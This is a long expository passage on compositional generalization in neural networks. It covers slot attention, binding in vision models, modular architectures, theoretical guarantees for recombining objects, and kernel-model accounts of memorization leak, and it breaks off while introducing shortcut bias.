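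A network could avoid this ambiguity by using a separate feature for each combination, but then what it learned about red cubes would not carry over to blue ones. Shared features allow recombination but also cause confusion. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) reports both effects in Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. Its representations of colored shapes looked more like a code with shared features than one with a separate feature for each combination. When it searched for a green T among other letters, its attention went mainly to those that shared a feature with the target, such as a red T or a green L.

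### How slot attention works

An object-centric representation gives each object its own vector, called a slot. The most widely used way to produce slots is the method that Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. An encoder first turns the picture into a set of vectors, one for each small patch. The method then works as follows:

1. Each slot starts as a random vector.
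2. Every patch gets a score for how well it matches each slot. The patch is then divided among the slots, and a slot's share is e^score divided by the sum of e^score over all slots.
3. Each slot computes an average of the patches, weighted by its share of each, and a small network uses this average to update the slot.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, usually for three rounds in total.

The slots compete because their shares of each patch add up to 1. In ordinary attention, each slot would instead divide its attention among the patches, so two slots could both attend mostly to the cube.

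A simplified example shows why the rounds matter. Every cube patch is (3, 0) and every sphere patch is (0, 3), with equal numbers of each, and two slots start at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). A patch's score with a slot is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, so a cube patch scores 1.8 with the first slot and 1.2 with the second. These scores give the first slot 65% of each cube patch. It also gets 35% of each sphere patch, so its weighted average is (1.94, 1.06). Its share of the cube patches rises to 93% in the second round and over 99.9% in the third. Locatello and colleagues saw a similar progression in their trained model, where some slots still covered parts of several objects after one round but had specialized by the second.

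Training does not require labels that show where the objects are. A decoder produces an image from each slot separately and combines these images, and gradient descent reduces the difference between the result and the original picture. All slots use the same weights, so any slot can hold any object. The number of slots can also change after training. A model trained with seven slots on scenes of up to six objects still separated the objects well when it was given eleven slots and scenes of up to ten objects.

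Slots therefore help with new collections of objects. It is less clear that they help with an unseen blue cube, because its slot is still a single vector that has to represent both "blue" and "cube".

### Slots compared with ordinary image features

In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) tested this with questions about rendered scenes. They built three synthetic worlds, in which an object type is one combination of all the properties listed:

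| World | Properties | Object types | Share used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex | shape, size, material | 192 | 80%, 40% or 20% |
| Super-CLEVR (vehicles) | shape, size, material, color, texture | 2,688 | 10%, 5% or 1% |
| MOVi-C (everyday items) | shape, size | 108 | 80%, 40% or 20% |

In each world, the researchers reserved a fixed 20% of the object types for testing, and the test scenes contained only those types. They used smaller shares of the types for training in Super-CLEVR because, with larger shares, models handled unseen vehicles as well as familiar ones. Every training set had 40,000 pictures, each with three to six objects and about 42 questions, so the sets differed in variety but not in size.

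The comparison started from DINOv2, an encoder that had already learned from a large collection of photographs. It turns each picture into 256 patch vectors. For the object-centric version, Kapl and colleagues trained slot attention to condense these into seven slots, enough for six objects and the background. A readout then received a question together with either the patch vectors or the slots. The readout was a transformer with two layers (small) or five (large). The table shows the accuracy of DINOv2's patch vectors on unseen object types, in percent, and the change in percentage points when slots replaced them:

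| World and training share | DINOv2, small readout | Change with slots | DINOv2, large readout | Change with slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex, 80% | 69.5 | +7.0 | 85.4 | −2.9 |
| CLEVRTex, 40% | 58.8 | +12.3 | 70.3 | +3.0 |
| CLEVRTex, 20% | 50.0 | +5.6 | 55.4 | +0.1 |
| Super-CLEVR, 10% | 60.9 | −0.3 | 68.1 | −3.5 |
| Super-CLEVR, 5% | 57.0 | +1.6 | 63.0 | −2.2 |
| Super-CLEVR, 1% | 49.7 | +1.2 | 51.7 | +0.4 |
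| MOVi-C, 80% | 57.5 | +1.0 | 60.0 | −0.8 |
| MOVi-C, 40% | 53.6 | +1.1 | 56.0 | −0.4 |
| MOVi-C, 20% | 51.4 | +1.6 | 54.0 | 0.0 |

With the small readout, slots helped in eight of the nine cases, but the gain was large only on CLEVRTex. With the large readout, most of the advantage disappeared. Kapl and colleagues conclude that slots generalize better when the training data is limited in variety or amount, or when the readout has limited computation. But the evidence for the hardest cases is weak. A readout that received only the question, without the picture, scored about 42% on CLEVRTex, 44% on Super-CLEVR and 48% on MOVi-C. After training on the least varied data, all the systems in the table were within about 14 points of this baseline, and with the large readout, slots and patches differed by at most 0.4 points.

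The advantage of slots depends on how slot attention condenses the picture, not only on how few vectors it produces. Kapl and colleagues tested this by adding a trainable layer that reduced DINOv2's output from 256 vectors to seven without slot attention. With the small readout and 40% of the CLEVRTex types, this lowered accuracy by 4.8 points, whereas slots had raised it by 12.3. Grouping similar patches into seven clusters lowered accuracy by 9.1 points. Expanding the slots to 256 vectors usually made them perform worse.

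They also compared the systems at equal computation. Each training step of the readout takes about four times as much computation with 256 vectors as with seven. With the most varied Super-CLEVR training data, DINOv2's patches needed 1.5 times the slots' computation to match them, and three times the slots' computation to reach their final lead of 3.5 points. With the least varied data, the patches did not catch up even with three times the computation.

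Some of the slots' losses may come from using too few slots. With eleven slots and the large readout, accuracy on CLEVRTex was 85.7%, 74.3% and 56.8%, slightly above DINOv2 in the first and third cases and 4 points above it in the second. Results with another encoder, SigLIP2, were similar, except that slots with the large readout were behind on Super-CLEVR at every level of variety. With the small readout, slots helped in all nine cases.

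### Why a larger readout catches up

A likely reason is that DINOv2's patch vectors already contain much of the information that slots make explicit. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to tell from two patch vectors whether the patches belonged to the same object. For the small version of DINOv2, which Kapl and colleagues used, the best classifier was right 86.7% of the time, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different". Accuracy was only 76.3% for MAE, a transformer pretrained with a different objective.

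The signal also weakens with distance. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) found that the farther apart two patches of the same object were, the harder it was to identify them as belonging together. This was also harder for large objects than for small ones, and neighboring objects of the same class were harder to tell apart than objects of different classes.

Grouping parts into objects is only part of binding, since a network must also record which properties each object has. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measure how much a representation reveals about which objects are present, beyond which properties are present. Suppose a picture is equally likely to show either a red cube and a blue sphere, or a blue cube and a red sphere. Both pictures contain the same properties, so a representation needs one more bit of information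 to distinguish them. In several pretrained transformers, the single vector that summarizes the picture held less than half of this binding information, while the full set of patch vectors held nearly all of it. A readout with enough capacity and training data could therefore extract it from the patch vectors, whereas slots make it available to a smaller readout.

Results on photographs also fit this. *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery* (Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2026) connected image encoders to a 7-billion-parameter language model and asked it questions about everyday scenes. On GQA, a standard set of such questions, DINOv2's 196 patch vectors gave 61.8% accuracy and the best set of seven slots gave 58.3%. *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies* (Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues, 2026) added a second level of slots for the parts of objects, but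 its best version scored 48.6% on GQA, against 49.3% for patches. Both studies show that condensing a photograph into slots loses some useful information, but they don't show how well slots handle new combinations, because neither withheld combinations from training.

Models can also keep objects apart without slots. People make binding errors when they see a crowded display only briefly, and avoid them by attending to one object at a time. Haputhanthri and colleagues took a similar approach with models that answer questions about pictures, training them to write down each object's coordinates before answering. This eliminated binding errors in their counting and search tasks, and the models also generalized better to scenes unlike those in training.

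### When the readout receives the true properties

In their most informative control, Kapl and colleagues removed the encoder and gave the readout the true properties of every object in the scene, so it no longer had to recognize anything. After training on the least varied CLEVRTex data, the large readout answered 99.6% of questions correctly for object types it had seen in training, but only 76.2% for unseen ones. The corresponding scores were 97.1% and 67.0% on Super-CLEVR, and 98.7% and 78.8% on MOVi-C. Perfect information about the parts was not enough, because the readout had not learned to use each property independently of the others. More variety in training largely solved the problem on CLEVRTex, where the score on unseen types rose to 97.5% when training included 40% of the types.

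Schott and colleagues had found that a simple readout generalized almost perfectly when it received the true factor values, but their readout only had to repeat those values. The readout here had to use them to answer questions about several objects. When it received slots instead of the true properties, its accuracy on unseen types after the least varied CLEVRTex training was 55.5%. Imperfect representations therefore account for about 21 points of the lost accuracy, but the readout lost 23 points even when it received the true properties.

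### Drawing a new combination and naming it

In their 2024 experiments, Montero and colleagues tested slot models on combinations that had defeated disentangled ones. They compared them with the Wasserstein autoencoder, which had failed on such combinations before. The table gives reconstruction errors, which are comparable only within a row:

| Withheld combinations | Slot model, training | Slot model, withheld | Autoencoder, training | Autoencoder, withheld |
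|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes: pills in half of the colors | 1.6 | 9.8 | 18.7 | 180.3 |
| dSprites: hearts at half of the rotations | 1.5 | 3.1 | 7.1 | 14.2 |
| Pentominoes: four shapes at half of the rotations | 1.1 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 10.6 |

The slot model clearly succeeded on 3D Shapes, since errors below about 20 are usually invisible. On dSprites, it seemed to identify the shape and rotation but drew the hearts incorrectly. Montero and colleagues suspected that rotating a heart creates small patterns that are new to the network. For example, the dip at the top of the heart looks different at each angle, and squares and ellipses have no dip.

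To test this explanation, the researchers made a dataset of pentominoes, shapes built from five equal squares. Pentominoes all have straight edges and right angles, so even with some combinations withheld, the network still saw these features at every rotation in other shapes. The model now drew the withheld combinations well. It also drew three shapes that were entirely absent from training, although its drawings were noticeably worse when six of the twelve shapes were missing.

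The pentomino result provides little evidence about competition between slots, because Montero and colleagues used a simplified model with one slot that only had to separate the shape from the background. They did this because models with several slots tended to split a single pentomino among them. They also ran each test only once, after preliminary tests had shown little variation between runs.

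A more serious limitation appeared when they trained a classifier to name the shape from the model's representation. The classifier was right 97.7% of the time on new pictures of familiar combinations, but only 49.9% of the time on the withheld ones. The model could draw a T at a new angle, but it did not represent the shape as a T in a way that carried over from familiar angles. Drawing a shape requires putting its edges and corners in the right places, which a network can do without a general representation of the shape.

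### TPR-Attention

If a readout can fail even with correct parts, another option is to build the separation of properties into the operations it performs. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization*, from August 2026, does this with Smolensky's tensor products. The roles are now properties such as color and shape, and the fillers are their values. A red cube is

color ⊗ red + shape ⊗ cube

and a blue sphere has the same form. To find the shape of the blue object, the method takes three steps:

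1. **Match.** It compares the color of each stored object with blue. If the vectors for different colors are at right angles, the red cube gets a weight of 0 and the blue sphere a weight of 1.
2. **Extract.** It reads the filler of the shape role from the weighted sum of the objects, which gives "sphere".
3. **Rebind.** It can transform this filler with a learned matrix and attach the result to a role in a new object.

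For the first two steps to work, the memory must hold the tensor product of each object with itself. A query matches against one copy and returns the other. If the memory held only the sum of the objects, a query for "blue" would show that something was blue but not which object. The same steps work for a blue cube even if blue and cube never occurred together in training.

The experiments used a simpler version of this mechanism to replace one property of an object. Given two objects and an instruction such as "color", a network had to output the first object with the color of the second. The training data excluded red squares, squares on the right, or large shapes on the right. Some tests gave the network an unseen combination as an input, while others had one only as the correct output. A single layer of TPR-Attention had lower error on these tests than a single layer of ordinary attention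 or of a residual network, which adds a learned change to its input.

The advantage remained when factors interacted, where the disentangled models had failed. To imitate an interaction, each object had an extra entry that depended on two of its factors together. For size and position, this entry was a scaled sum of their vectors. For shape and color, it came from a table of random numbers.

The shape-and-color version is a questionable test of generalization. Each pairing of a shape and a color has its own numbers in the table, and if these are independent, no method could work out the numbers for a red square from the other pairings when the red square appears only in the correct output. TPR-Attention's lower error in that case must come from the remaining entries. The size-and-position version is fairer because its rule also applies to unseen combinations.

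The task also closely matches the mechanism, since replacing a property amounts to subtracting one pairing of role and filler and adding another. The networks received the true factor values, already divided into roles, instead of images, so using TPR-Attention on images would still require an encoder to supply these values. The experiments tested only single layers, so they do not show whether the advantage would persist in a deeper network.

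## What do built-in modules and mathematical guarantees require?

TPR-Attention builds structure into a single operation. A designer can also divide a whole network into modules, smaller networks that each do one part of a task. Neural module networks, which Jacob Andreas and colleagues introduced in 2016, use this design to answer questions about pictures. For the question "Is there a cup on the table?", one module might search for a cup, another might search for a table, and a third might compare their positions.

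*Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) introduced SQOOP, a set of questions about relative positions, to test whether such modules can handle unseen pairs of objects. Each picture shows five letters or digits. The 36 characters and four relations (left of, right of, above and below) allow 5,040 questions. In the hardest version, training paired each character that came first in a question with only one second character, so it covered 144 questions and the test used the other 4,896. Every training set contained a million examples, so the versions differed in the variety of questions but not in size.

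The researchers connected the same three modules in two ways. In the tree layout, the first two modules each receive the picture and one of the characters' names, and the third combines their outputs. In the chain layout, only the first module receives the picture, and each later module works on the previous module's output.

On the hardest version, the tree was almost perfect and the chain did barely better than guessing. The chain could learn the task when training included every question, so it failed only on new pairs. Two general-purpose networks for visual questions, MAC and FiLM, got 13.7% and 34.7% of the answers wrong. The tree's third module can learn to compare two locations regardless of which characters occupy them. But *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021) points out that the modules can't be compared directly with ordinary networks,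 because they receive the best layout in advance.

### Learning the layout

Bahdanau and colleagues then let training choose between the tree and the chain by adjusting the probability of using the tree. They tried two types of module. In type A, all the weights depend on the question's words, while type B shares most of its weights across questions. On the hardest version, the outcome depended heavily on the starting probability:

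| Initial probability of the tree | Type A: final probability | Type A: errors | Type B: final probability | Type B: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 31.9% | 0% | 47.5% |
| 50% | 56% | 1.6% | 94% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 96% | 0.2% | 100% | 0.4% |

The chain also fits the training questions, so gradient descent was unlikely to move away from it. In a realistic task with many possible layouts, the chance of getting the right one would probably be lower than 10%.

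In another experiment, they fixed the tree but let each module learn which words to respond to. Errors averaged 27.2% when each character had one partner in training and 2.8% when each had two. Slightly more varied training data could therefore partly make up for not specifying in advance which words each module responds to.

### Do modules specialize without help?

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, studied how to assign work to modules. In their simplest task, a network receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label c that selects a rule. The correct answer is αx₁ + βx₂, where c determines α and β. They used between 2 and 32 rules and gave each modular network as many modules as rules.

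They trained about 20,000 models of four types. One type was a single network without modules. The other three had modules and differed in how they weighted the modules' outputs. One learned to set the weights from the entire input, one learned to set them from the rule label alone, and one used a fixed assignment of one module to each rule.

The fixed assignment usually did best, especially with many rules. Networks that learned the assignment from the entire input generally beat the undivided network, but often only slightly. In many of them, some modules did almost nothing while others handled several rules. Mittal and colleagues measured this collapse as

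1 − number of modules × share of the work done by the least-used module.

With four modules, the collapse score is 1 − 4 × 0.25 = 0 if all are used equally and 1 if one is idle. Collapse worsened as the number of rules increased, even when the assignment depended only on the rule label. The tests outside the training distribution used larger numbers or different sequence lengths, not unseen combinations. The results show that training often fails to produce the intended division of labor, but not how well that division supports recombination.

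Separate channels can work well when they match the task. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) considers functions that process two inputs separately before combining them, of the form χ[ψ₁(x₁) + ψ₂(x₂)]. A network with a separate channel for each input generalized far outside its training range. When the target was a bell-shaped Gaussian function, each channel correctly learned a quadratic function. The designers knew in advance that the inputs were separable, and mathematical guarantees make such assumptions explicit.

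### Adding two objects together

Consider a picture with only three pixels and two objects. Object A has brightness 5 and can be on the left or in the middle. Object B has brightness 3 and can be on the right or in the middle. A network trains on the first three pictures in this table and must predict the fourth:

| A | B | Picture if brightness adds | Picture if A hides B |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | right | 5, 0, 3 | 5, 0, 3 |
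| middle | right | 0, 5, 3 | 0, 5, 3 |
| left | middle | 5, 3, 0 | 5, 3, 0 |
| middle | middle | **0, 8, 0** | **0, 5, 0** |

If brightness adds, the fourth picture equals the second plus the third minus the first, which gives 0, 8, 0. This works because moving A changes the picture in the same way wherever B is. The same calculation predicts any unseen pair from pictures that show each object in each position.

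If A hides B, the calculation still gives 8 for the middle pixel, but the correct value is 5. The training pictures are the same in both cases, so a model cannot learn from them which rule applies. Shading causes a similar problem. If A casts a shadow on B, the effect of moving A depends on where B is.

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, turn this reasoning into a theorem. Its main conditions are:

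1. **The model uses the correct rule of combination.** A picture has the form f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K)), where z_k lists the properties of object k, φ_k renders it separately, and C combines the results. The model may learn its own φ_k but must have the same C.
2. **Training includes every setting of every object.** For each k, the values of z_k that occur in training must be the same as those in the test.
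3. **Training reveals every part of each rendered object.** For each value of z_k, there must be a finite set of training examples with that value for which the sum of the matrices ∂C/∂φ_k has full rank. Full rank means that no part of the rendered object remains undetermined.

For addition, ∂C/∂φ_k is the identity matrix, so one example satisfies the third condition. When A hides B, the matrix for B has a 1 for each visible pixel and a 0 for each hidden one. The sum of these matrices over the training examples has full rank only if every pixel of B is visible in at least one example. The argument for addition therefore doesn't apply to occlusion, but the guarantee still holds if the model knows the occlusion rule and the training examples together show all of B.

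The theorem also assumes smooth functions, one point where the model's separate renderings are known to be correct, and a perfect fit to the training data. If all these assumptions hold, the model draws every new combination correctly.

Wiedemer and colleagues gave networks the true properties of two simple shapes and trained them to draw the picture. Training varied one shape while keeping the other close to a standard form. On a scale where 1 is perfect, an ordinary network scored 0.95 on familiar combinations but −0.50 across all combinations. A network with the right rule built in scored 0.96 on familiar combinations and 0.95 across all of them. Its score across all combinations fell to 0.59 when the shapes were always so close together that parts of one stayed hidden.

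### When the model must find the objects itself

That theorem covers only generating pictures from known properties. Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023) removed this restriction in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* by considering an autoencoder that receives only pictures, divides each into slots, as slot attention does, and reconstructs it.

Their proof assumes that each pixel depends on at most one object at a time, which excludes occlusion, and that an object's pixels share information. Training must include every setting of each object, in a region without gaps or dents (formally, a convex one). The decoder must be additive, meaning that it draws each slot separately and adds the results:

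f̂(z) = φ₁(z₁) + … + φ_K(z_K).

An additive decoder that works on the training pictures can draw new combinations, but the encoder may still misread them. The proof therefore also requires compositional consistency, which training can encourage as follows:

1. Encode two training pictures and randomly mix their slots.
2. Draw the new scene that the mixed slots z′ describe.
3. Encode this drawing and penalize the squared difference ‖ĝ(f̂(z′)) − z′‖², where ĝ is the encoder.

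The researchers added these ingredients to a slot attention model one at a time. They trained it on scenes of two objects that never overlapped, and scored how well the slots captured each object's properties and how well the model redrew the picture. Scores on familiar combinations were 0.99 throughout, but those on new combinations varied:

| Model | Object properties | Redrawing |
|---|---|---|
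| standard slot attention | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| with an additive decoder | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| with consistency training too | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| with a fixed starting point for the slots too | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The additive decoder helped little until the encoder also learned to represent recombined scenes. This fits earlier experiments by Montero and colleagues, in which encoders mapped new combinations to the wrong points in latent space even when the decoder could generate them.

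Mixing parts at random can produce impossible scenes, such as one with two backgrounds. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (Jung, Lee and Hong, 2025) uses different mixing rules for different kinds of parts. Objects can be exchanged freely, but a property can replace only a property of the same kind, such as one color for another. The designer therefore puts knowledge about the parts into the mixing rules instead of the architecture.

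### Allowing parts to interact

Assuming that objects do not interact excludes most real scenes. *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) uses the weaker assumption that parts of the same object interact in more complex ways than parts of different objects. For example, a car can move without changing the street around it, but its front half cannot move without its back half.

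To state this formally, let a be a number describing one object and b a number describing another. Their interaction in a pixel's brightness p can have different orders:

- **Order 0:** p depends on a or b, but not both.
- **Order 1:** p = g(a) + h(b), so both matter but neither changes the other's effect.
- **Order 2:** p = g(a) + h(b) + cab, so each can change the other's effect, but only in this simple way.

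For n ≥ 1, two objects interact at most at order n if all derivatives of order n + 1 or higher that involve both objects are zero. At order 1, for example, ∂²p/∂a∂b = 0. The assumption is that different objects interact at most at order n, while the numbers describing a single object cannot be split into two groups that interact at most at order n.

Brady and colleagues prove, for orders up to 2, that this assumption allows a model to separate the objects and generalize to new combinations. The second order covers some kinds of shading. If a is the strength of a light and b is how much of it a surface reflects, brightness is c·ab for some constant c, which can be learned from training examples that vary both a and b. Occlusion generally does not fit, because B's contribution to a pixel switches on or off as A's edge passes, and a simple product of a and b does not describe that switch.

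### Tasks that share modules

The guarantees so far concern pictures, but modules can also be skills that a network combines to perform tasks. Schug and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, study this with hypernetworks, which generate the weights of another network. *Modular Deep Learning* (2023) describes a hypernetwork as a stack of modules mixed according to a code for the task:

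weights = z₁θ₁ + z₂θ₂ + … + z_Mθ_M,

where θ_m contains the weights of module m and z_m is its share in the task. Schug and colleagues prove that a learner can recover the modules from demonstrations, up to a linear transformation, without training on an exponential number of combinations. "Up to a linear transformation" means that each learned module may be a weighted mixture of the true ones, which does no harm if the task codes change to match.

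The training tasks must include every module, and they must also be connected. Suppose some tasks combine modules 1 and 2 and others combine 3 and 4. A network could learn each pair in its own internal format, so modules 1 and 3 might not work together in a task that needs both. Adding tasks that combine 2 and 3 links the two groups. Formally, if two training tasks are linked whenever they share a module, every training task must be reachable from every other through these links.

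Transformers may have a related structure without a designer adding it. In *Attention as a Hypernetwork*, Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) rewrite ordinary multi-head attention as a hypernetwork whose code specifies the operation between each pair of positions. This reformulation does not show that a transformer's training tasks satisfy the conditions for recovering modules.

### Is an encoder alone enough?

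Most successful vision systems use an encoder without a decoder. In *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) show that such systems can generalize compositionally in principle, but that the required inductive bias is much harder to build in.

A decoder starts from the objects' properties, so its constraint has the same form for every combination, familiar or new. An encoder starts from pixels, and the pictures a scene can produce fill only a thin, curved surface within the space of all possible pixel values. The encoder's constraint depends on the directions along that surface, and a designer who has never seen the new combinations does not know how the surface curves near them.

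The problem is severe when the number of pixel values is at least the cube of the number of properties. The first and second derivatives of a correct encoder at a given picture can then take almost any values, so they have no general pattern for a designer to enforce. A 64-by-64 color picture has 12,288 pixel values, enough for this result to apply to scenes with up to 23 properties. The lack of a pattern may help explain why no architecture in Schott and colleagues' tests was best on every dataset.

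Brady and colleagues tested encoders on realistic computer-generated pictures of animals. Every model was at least 99.8% accurate on familiar combinations. The table shows accuracy on unseen ones, in percent, for encoders trained from scratch with labels or as part of a VAE:

| Unseen combination | Slot attention, labels | Transformer, labels | Transformer, VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal and background | 0.002 | 0.008 | 7.9 |
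| animal and texture | 53.2 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| two animals | 98.0 | 95.9 | 99.9 |

The animals never overlapped, so no two interacted in the picture. This makes the encoder's constraint simpler, which fits the high scores in the last row. Encoders pretrained on large image collections did much better on the other two tests, so the theory does not imply that encoders must fail, though they may need far more data.

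A decoder can be used to improve the encoder's output in two ways, replay and search. Replay trains the encoder on recombined scenes, as in consistency training. Search starts from the encoder's output and adjusts it by gradient descent until the image the decoder produces from it matches the input image. Replay greatly improved accuracy on new backgrounds, and search improved it further. Only search was available for new textures, because the slots represented animals and backgrounds, so recombining them could not put a new texture on an animal.

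### Does recognizing symbols lead to composition?

A system can recognize every part and still fail to use the parts together. Researchers who combine neural networks with symbolic logic often assume that once a network can turn pixels into symbols, a step they call grounding, it will also be able to combine those symbols. In *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, Shahid and Rothe (2026) tested this assumption on pictures of number puzzles such as Sudoku.

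Their baseline learned to produce the complete solution in one step. Their own system, iLTN, keeps a table of probabilities for the digit in each cell. At each step, it adjusts the table to reduce violations of the puzzle's rules, and training rewards progress toward the solution throughout. Both systems recognized about 95% of the digits used in training, but they differed on new puzzles:

| Test | Baseline | iLTN |
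|---|---|---|
| unseen digits | 4 of 50 solved | 31 of 50 solved |
| new arithmetic rules | 22% | 52% |
| harder puzzles that need longer chains of familiar rules | 4% | 36% |

Only the last test mainly concerns new combinations of familiar parts, since the others introduce new digits or rules. The baseline also had to solve each puzzle in a single step, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of grounding from that of working in steps. Still, the results are evidence against the assumption that accurate recognition is enough. So is the earlier result from Kapl and colleagues, whose readout often failed on new object types even when given their true properties.

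A version of iLTN that received the correct symbols, instead of having to infer them from pictures, solved on average about eight fewer puzzles out of 50 than the full system. Shahid and Rothe suggest that learning from uncertain input made the full system's reasoning more robust, but they did not test this explanation separately.

### Which conditions can be checked?

A designer can build a decoder to be additive, but it is harder to establish whether the world combines its parts by addition, since the three training pictures in the example fit both addition and occlusion. Knowing how the data were generated can settle the question, as it does for rendered scenes.

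An experimenter can easily check coverage when every example has labels for all the relevant factors, by listing the values that occur. Photographs rarely have such labels. It is even harder to check that training reveals every part of an object, because that requires knowing what its hidden parts look like. A designer who knows which modules each task uses can also check whether the tasks are connected. In language models, it is uncertain what the modules are. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) treats a model's skills, and the routes that pass results between them, as hidden variables and gives sufficient conditions for recovering them from training data.

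Jung and colleagues found that an encoder could achieve a misleadingly low consistency error on recombined scenes by placing all pictures close together in its representation, even when the drawings did not match the slots. They changed the training so that each recombined scene also had to be distinguishable from other pictures.

The guarantee for drawing new combinations also requires a perfect fit to the training data, which real networks only approximate. Wiedemer and colleagues do not bound how much a small training error could grow on new combinations. However, a network can still succeed when it violates a condition. One of their models combined objects using transparency, which made their theorem's third condition impossible to satisfy, but it still scored 0.98 across all combinations.

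## What must a network's internal representation look like?

The guarantees for drawing new scenes depend on the form of the decoder. A network that only answers questions has no decoder, so its success on an unseen combination depends on how its encoder arranges inputs and what its readout learns from that arrangement. Kapl and colleagues found that a readout can fail even when it receives the true properties of every object.

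Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, explain failures of this kind with kernel models. A kernel model keeps its representation fixed and trains only a linear readout. Its answer to an input x is a weighted sum of the similarities between x and the training examples:

f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + …

Here K is the similarity of two representations, and training sets the weights a₁, a₂ and so on. Very wide networks and networks with large initial weights behave approximately like kernel models, because training changes their internal representations only a little.

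Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many values they share. A red cube is then as similar to a red sphere as to a blue cube. This seems ideal for recombination, because the model can generalize only from shared values.

Even so, they prove that such a model can only add up numbers assigned to parts, and to combinations of parts, that occurred in training. For a colored shape from the training set, the answer has the form

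f₁(shape) + f₂(color) + f₁₂(shape, color).

The last term lets the model learn any answer for a given combination of shape and color. Training never sets this term for an unseen combination, so the model's answer is just f₁(shape) + f₂(color). With three factors, the model can also use familiar pairs. For example, its answer for a small blue cube can include a term for "blue cube" if training contained large blue cubes.

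### A task that addition cannot solve

This limit rules out some simple tasks, such as transitive equivalence, where items belong to hidden groups and the model must judge whether two items are in the same group. If it has learned that A goes with B and B goes with C, it should infer that A goes with C.

Suppose A and B belong to one group and D and E to another, and training included none of the pairs A–B, D–E, A–E and D–B. The first two should get high scores and the last two low ones. But if each score is a sum of one number per item, the totals must be equal:

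[f₁(A) + f₂(B)] + [f₁(D) + f₂(E)] = [f₁(A) + f₂(E)] + [f₁(D) + f₂(B)]

So no choice of numbers works. An additive rule does work for ranking, though the task looks similar. To infer that A > C from A > B and B > C, a model can give each item a number and subtract C's number from A's.

A model must change its internal representation to solve transitive equivalence. If it came to represent A, B and C similarly, what its readout learned about B would carry over to A. A kernel model cannot make this change, but a network that also trains its encoder might. Lippl and Stachenfeld therefore attribute the limit to one learning mechanism, not to all neural networks.

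### Memorization leak

A model can also fail on a task that an additive rule would solve. As an illustration, take two factors with values 0 and 1, where the correct answer is their sum. The training set contains three of the four combinations:

(0,0) → 0, (0,1) → 1, (1,0) → 1

The additive rule gives 2 for the missing combination, (1,1). Let the similarity of two inputs be the number of values they share, plus b if they share the whole combination. A larger b means the representation encodes whole combinations more strongly.

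Many readouts fit the three examples perfectly. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, which mathematicians call the minimum-norm solution. Without an intercept (a constant added to every answer), it predicts the following for (1,1):

2(2 + b) / ((2 + b)² − 2)

| b | Error on training examples | Prediction for (1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
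| 0.1 | 0 | 1.74 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.86 |

For b = 1, the readout gives each 0 a weight of 1/7 and each 1 a weight of 3/7. It also gives the combination (0,1) its own weight of 3/7, so the total for that example is 1/7 + 3/7 + 3/7 = 1. The total for (1,1) falls short of 1 because that combination has no weight of its own, which leaves only 3/7 + 3/7 = 6/7.

The correct rule, which gives each 1 in the input a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 0, also fits the training examples. But its squared weights add up to 2, while those of the partly memorized solution, which has the minimum norm, add up to 0.86. The minimum-norm solution spreads an answer over several small weights, some of which belong to whole combinations that will not occur again.

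Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak. They derive its size for a family of addition tasks in which each item stands for a hidden number and these numbers average zero. Training includes every pair with at least one item from a chosen set of p items, whose numbers also average zero. The model's answer to a new pair is then the correct sum multiplied by

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S),

where S is the share of the representation that encodes each item separately. If the representation does not encode whole pairs at all, S is ½ and m is 1. With S = 0.4 and p = 1, m is 0.67, so the model answers 4 when the correct sum is 6. With p = 4, m rises to 0.89. Schott and colleagues also found predictions that shrank toward the average, but for values outside the training range. Here every item is familiar.

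A network's depth affects S. In networks with random weights, additional layers shift the representation toward whole combinations. For ReLU networks, which set negative signals to zero, Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that only whole combinations remain in the limit of infinite depth, which effectively makes the model a lookup table.

The researchers tested the theory on ordinary networks trained with backpropagation. Each image showed two digits or two everyday objects side by side, and the network had to add the numbers assigned to their categories. Predictions for new pairs shrank roughly in proportion, as the formula implies. When the researchers moved the digits farther apart, a convolutional network encoded them more separately and its predictions shrank less. Larger training sets also helped.

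The distance experiment is the most convincing of these, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the error changed with it. The evidence from larger image networks is weaker, because those networks did not fit the training data perfectly and distance had only a slight effect on the vision transformers.

### Shortcut bias

The second failure arises when part of the input happens to predict the answer in the training data. In Lippl and Stachenfeld's example, each input has a context and two features. Each feature has six possible values, divided into two categories. In context 1 the correct answer is the category of the first feature, and in context 2 it is the category of the second.

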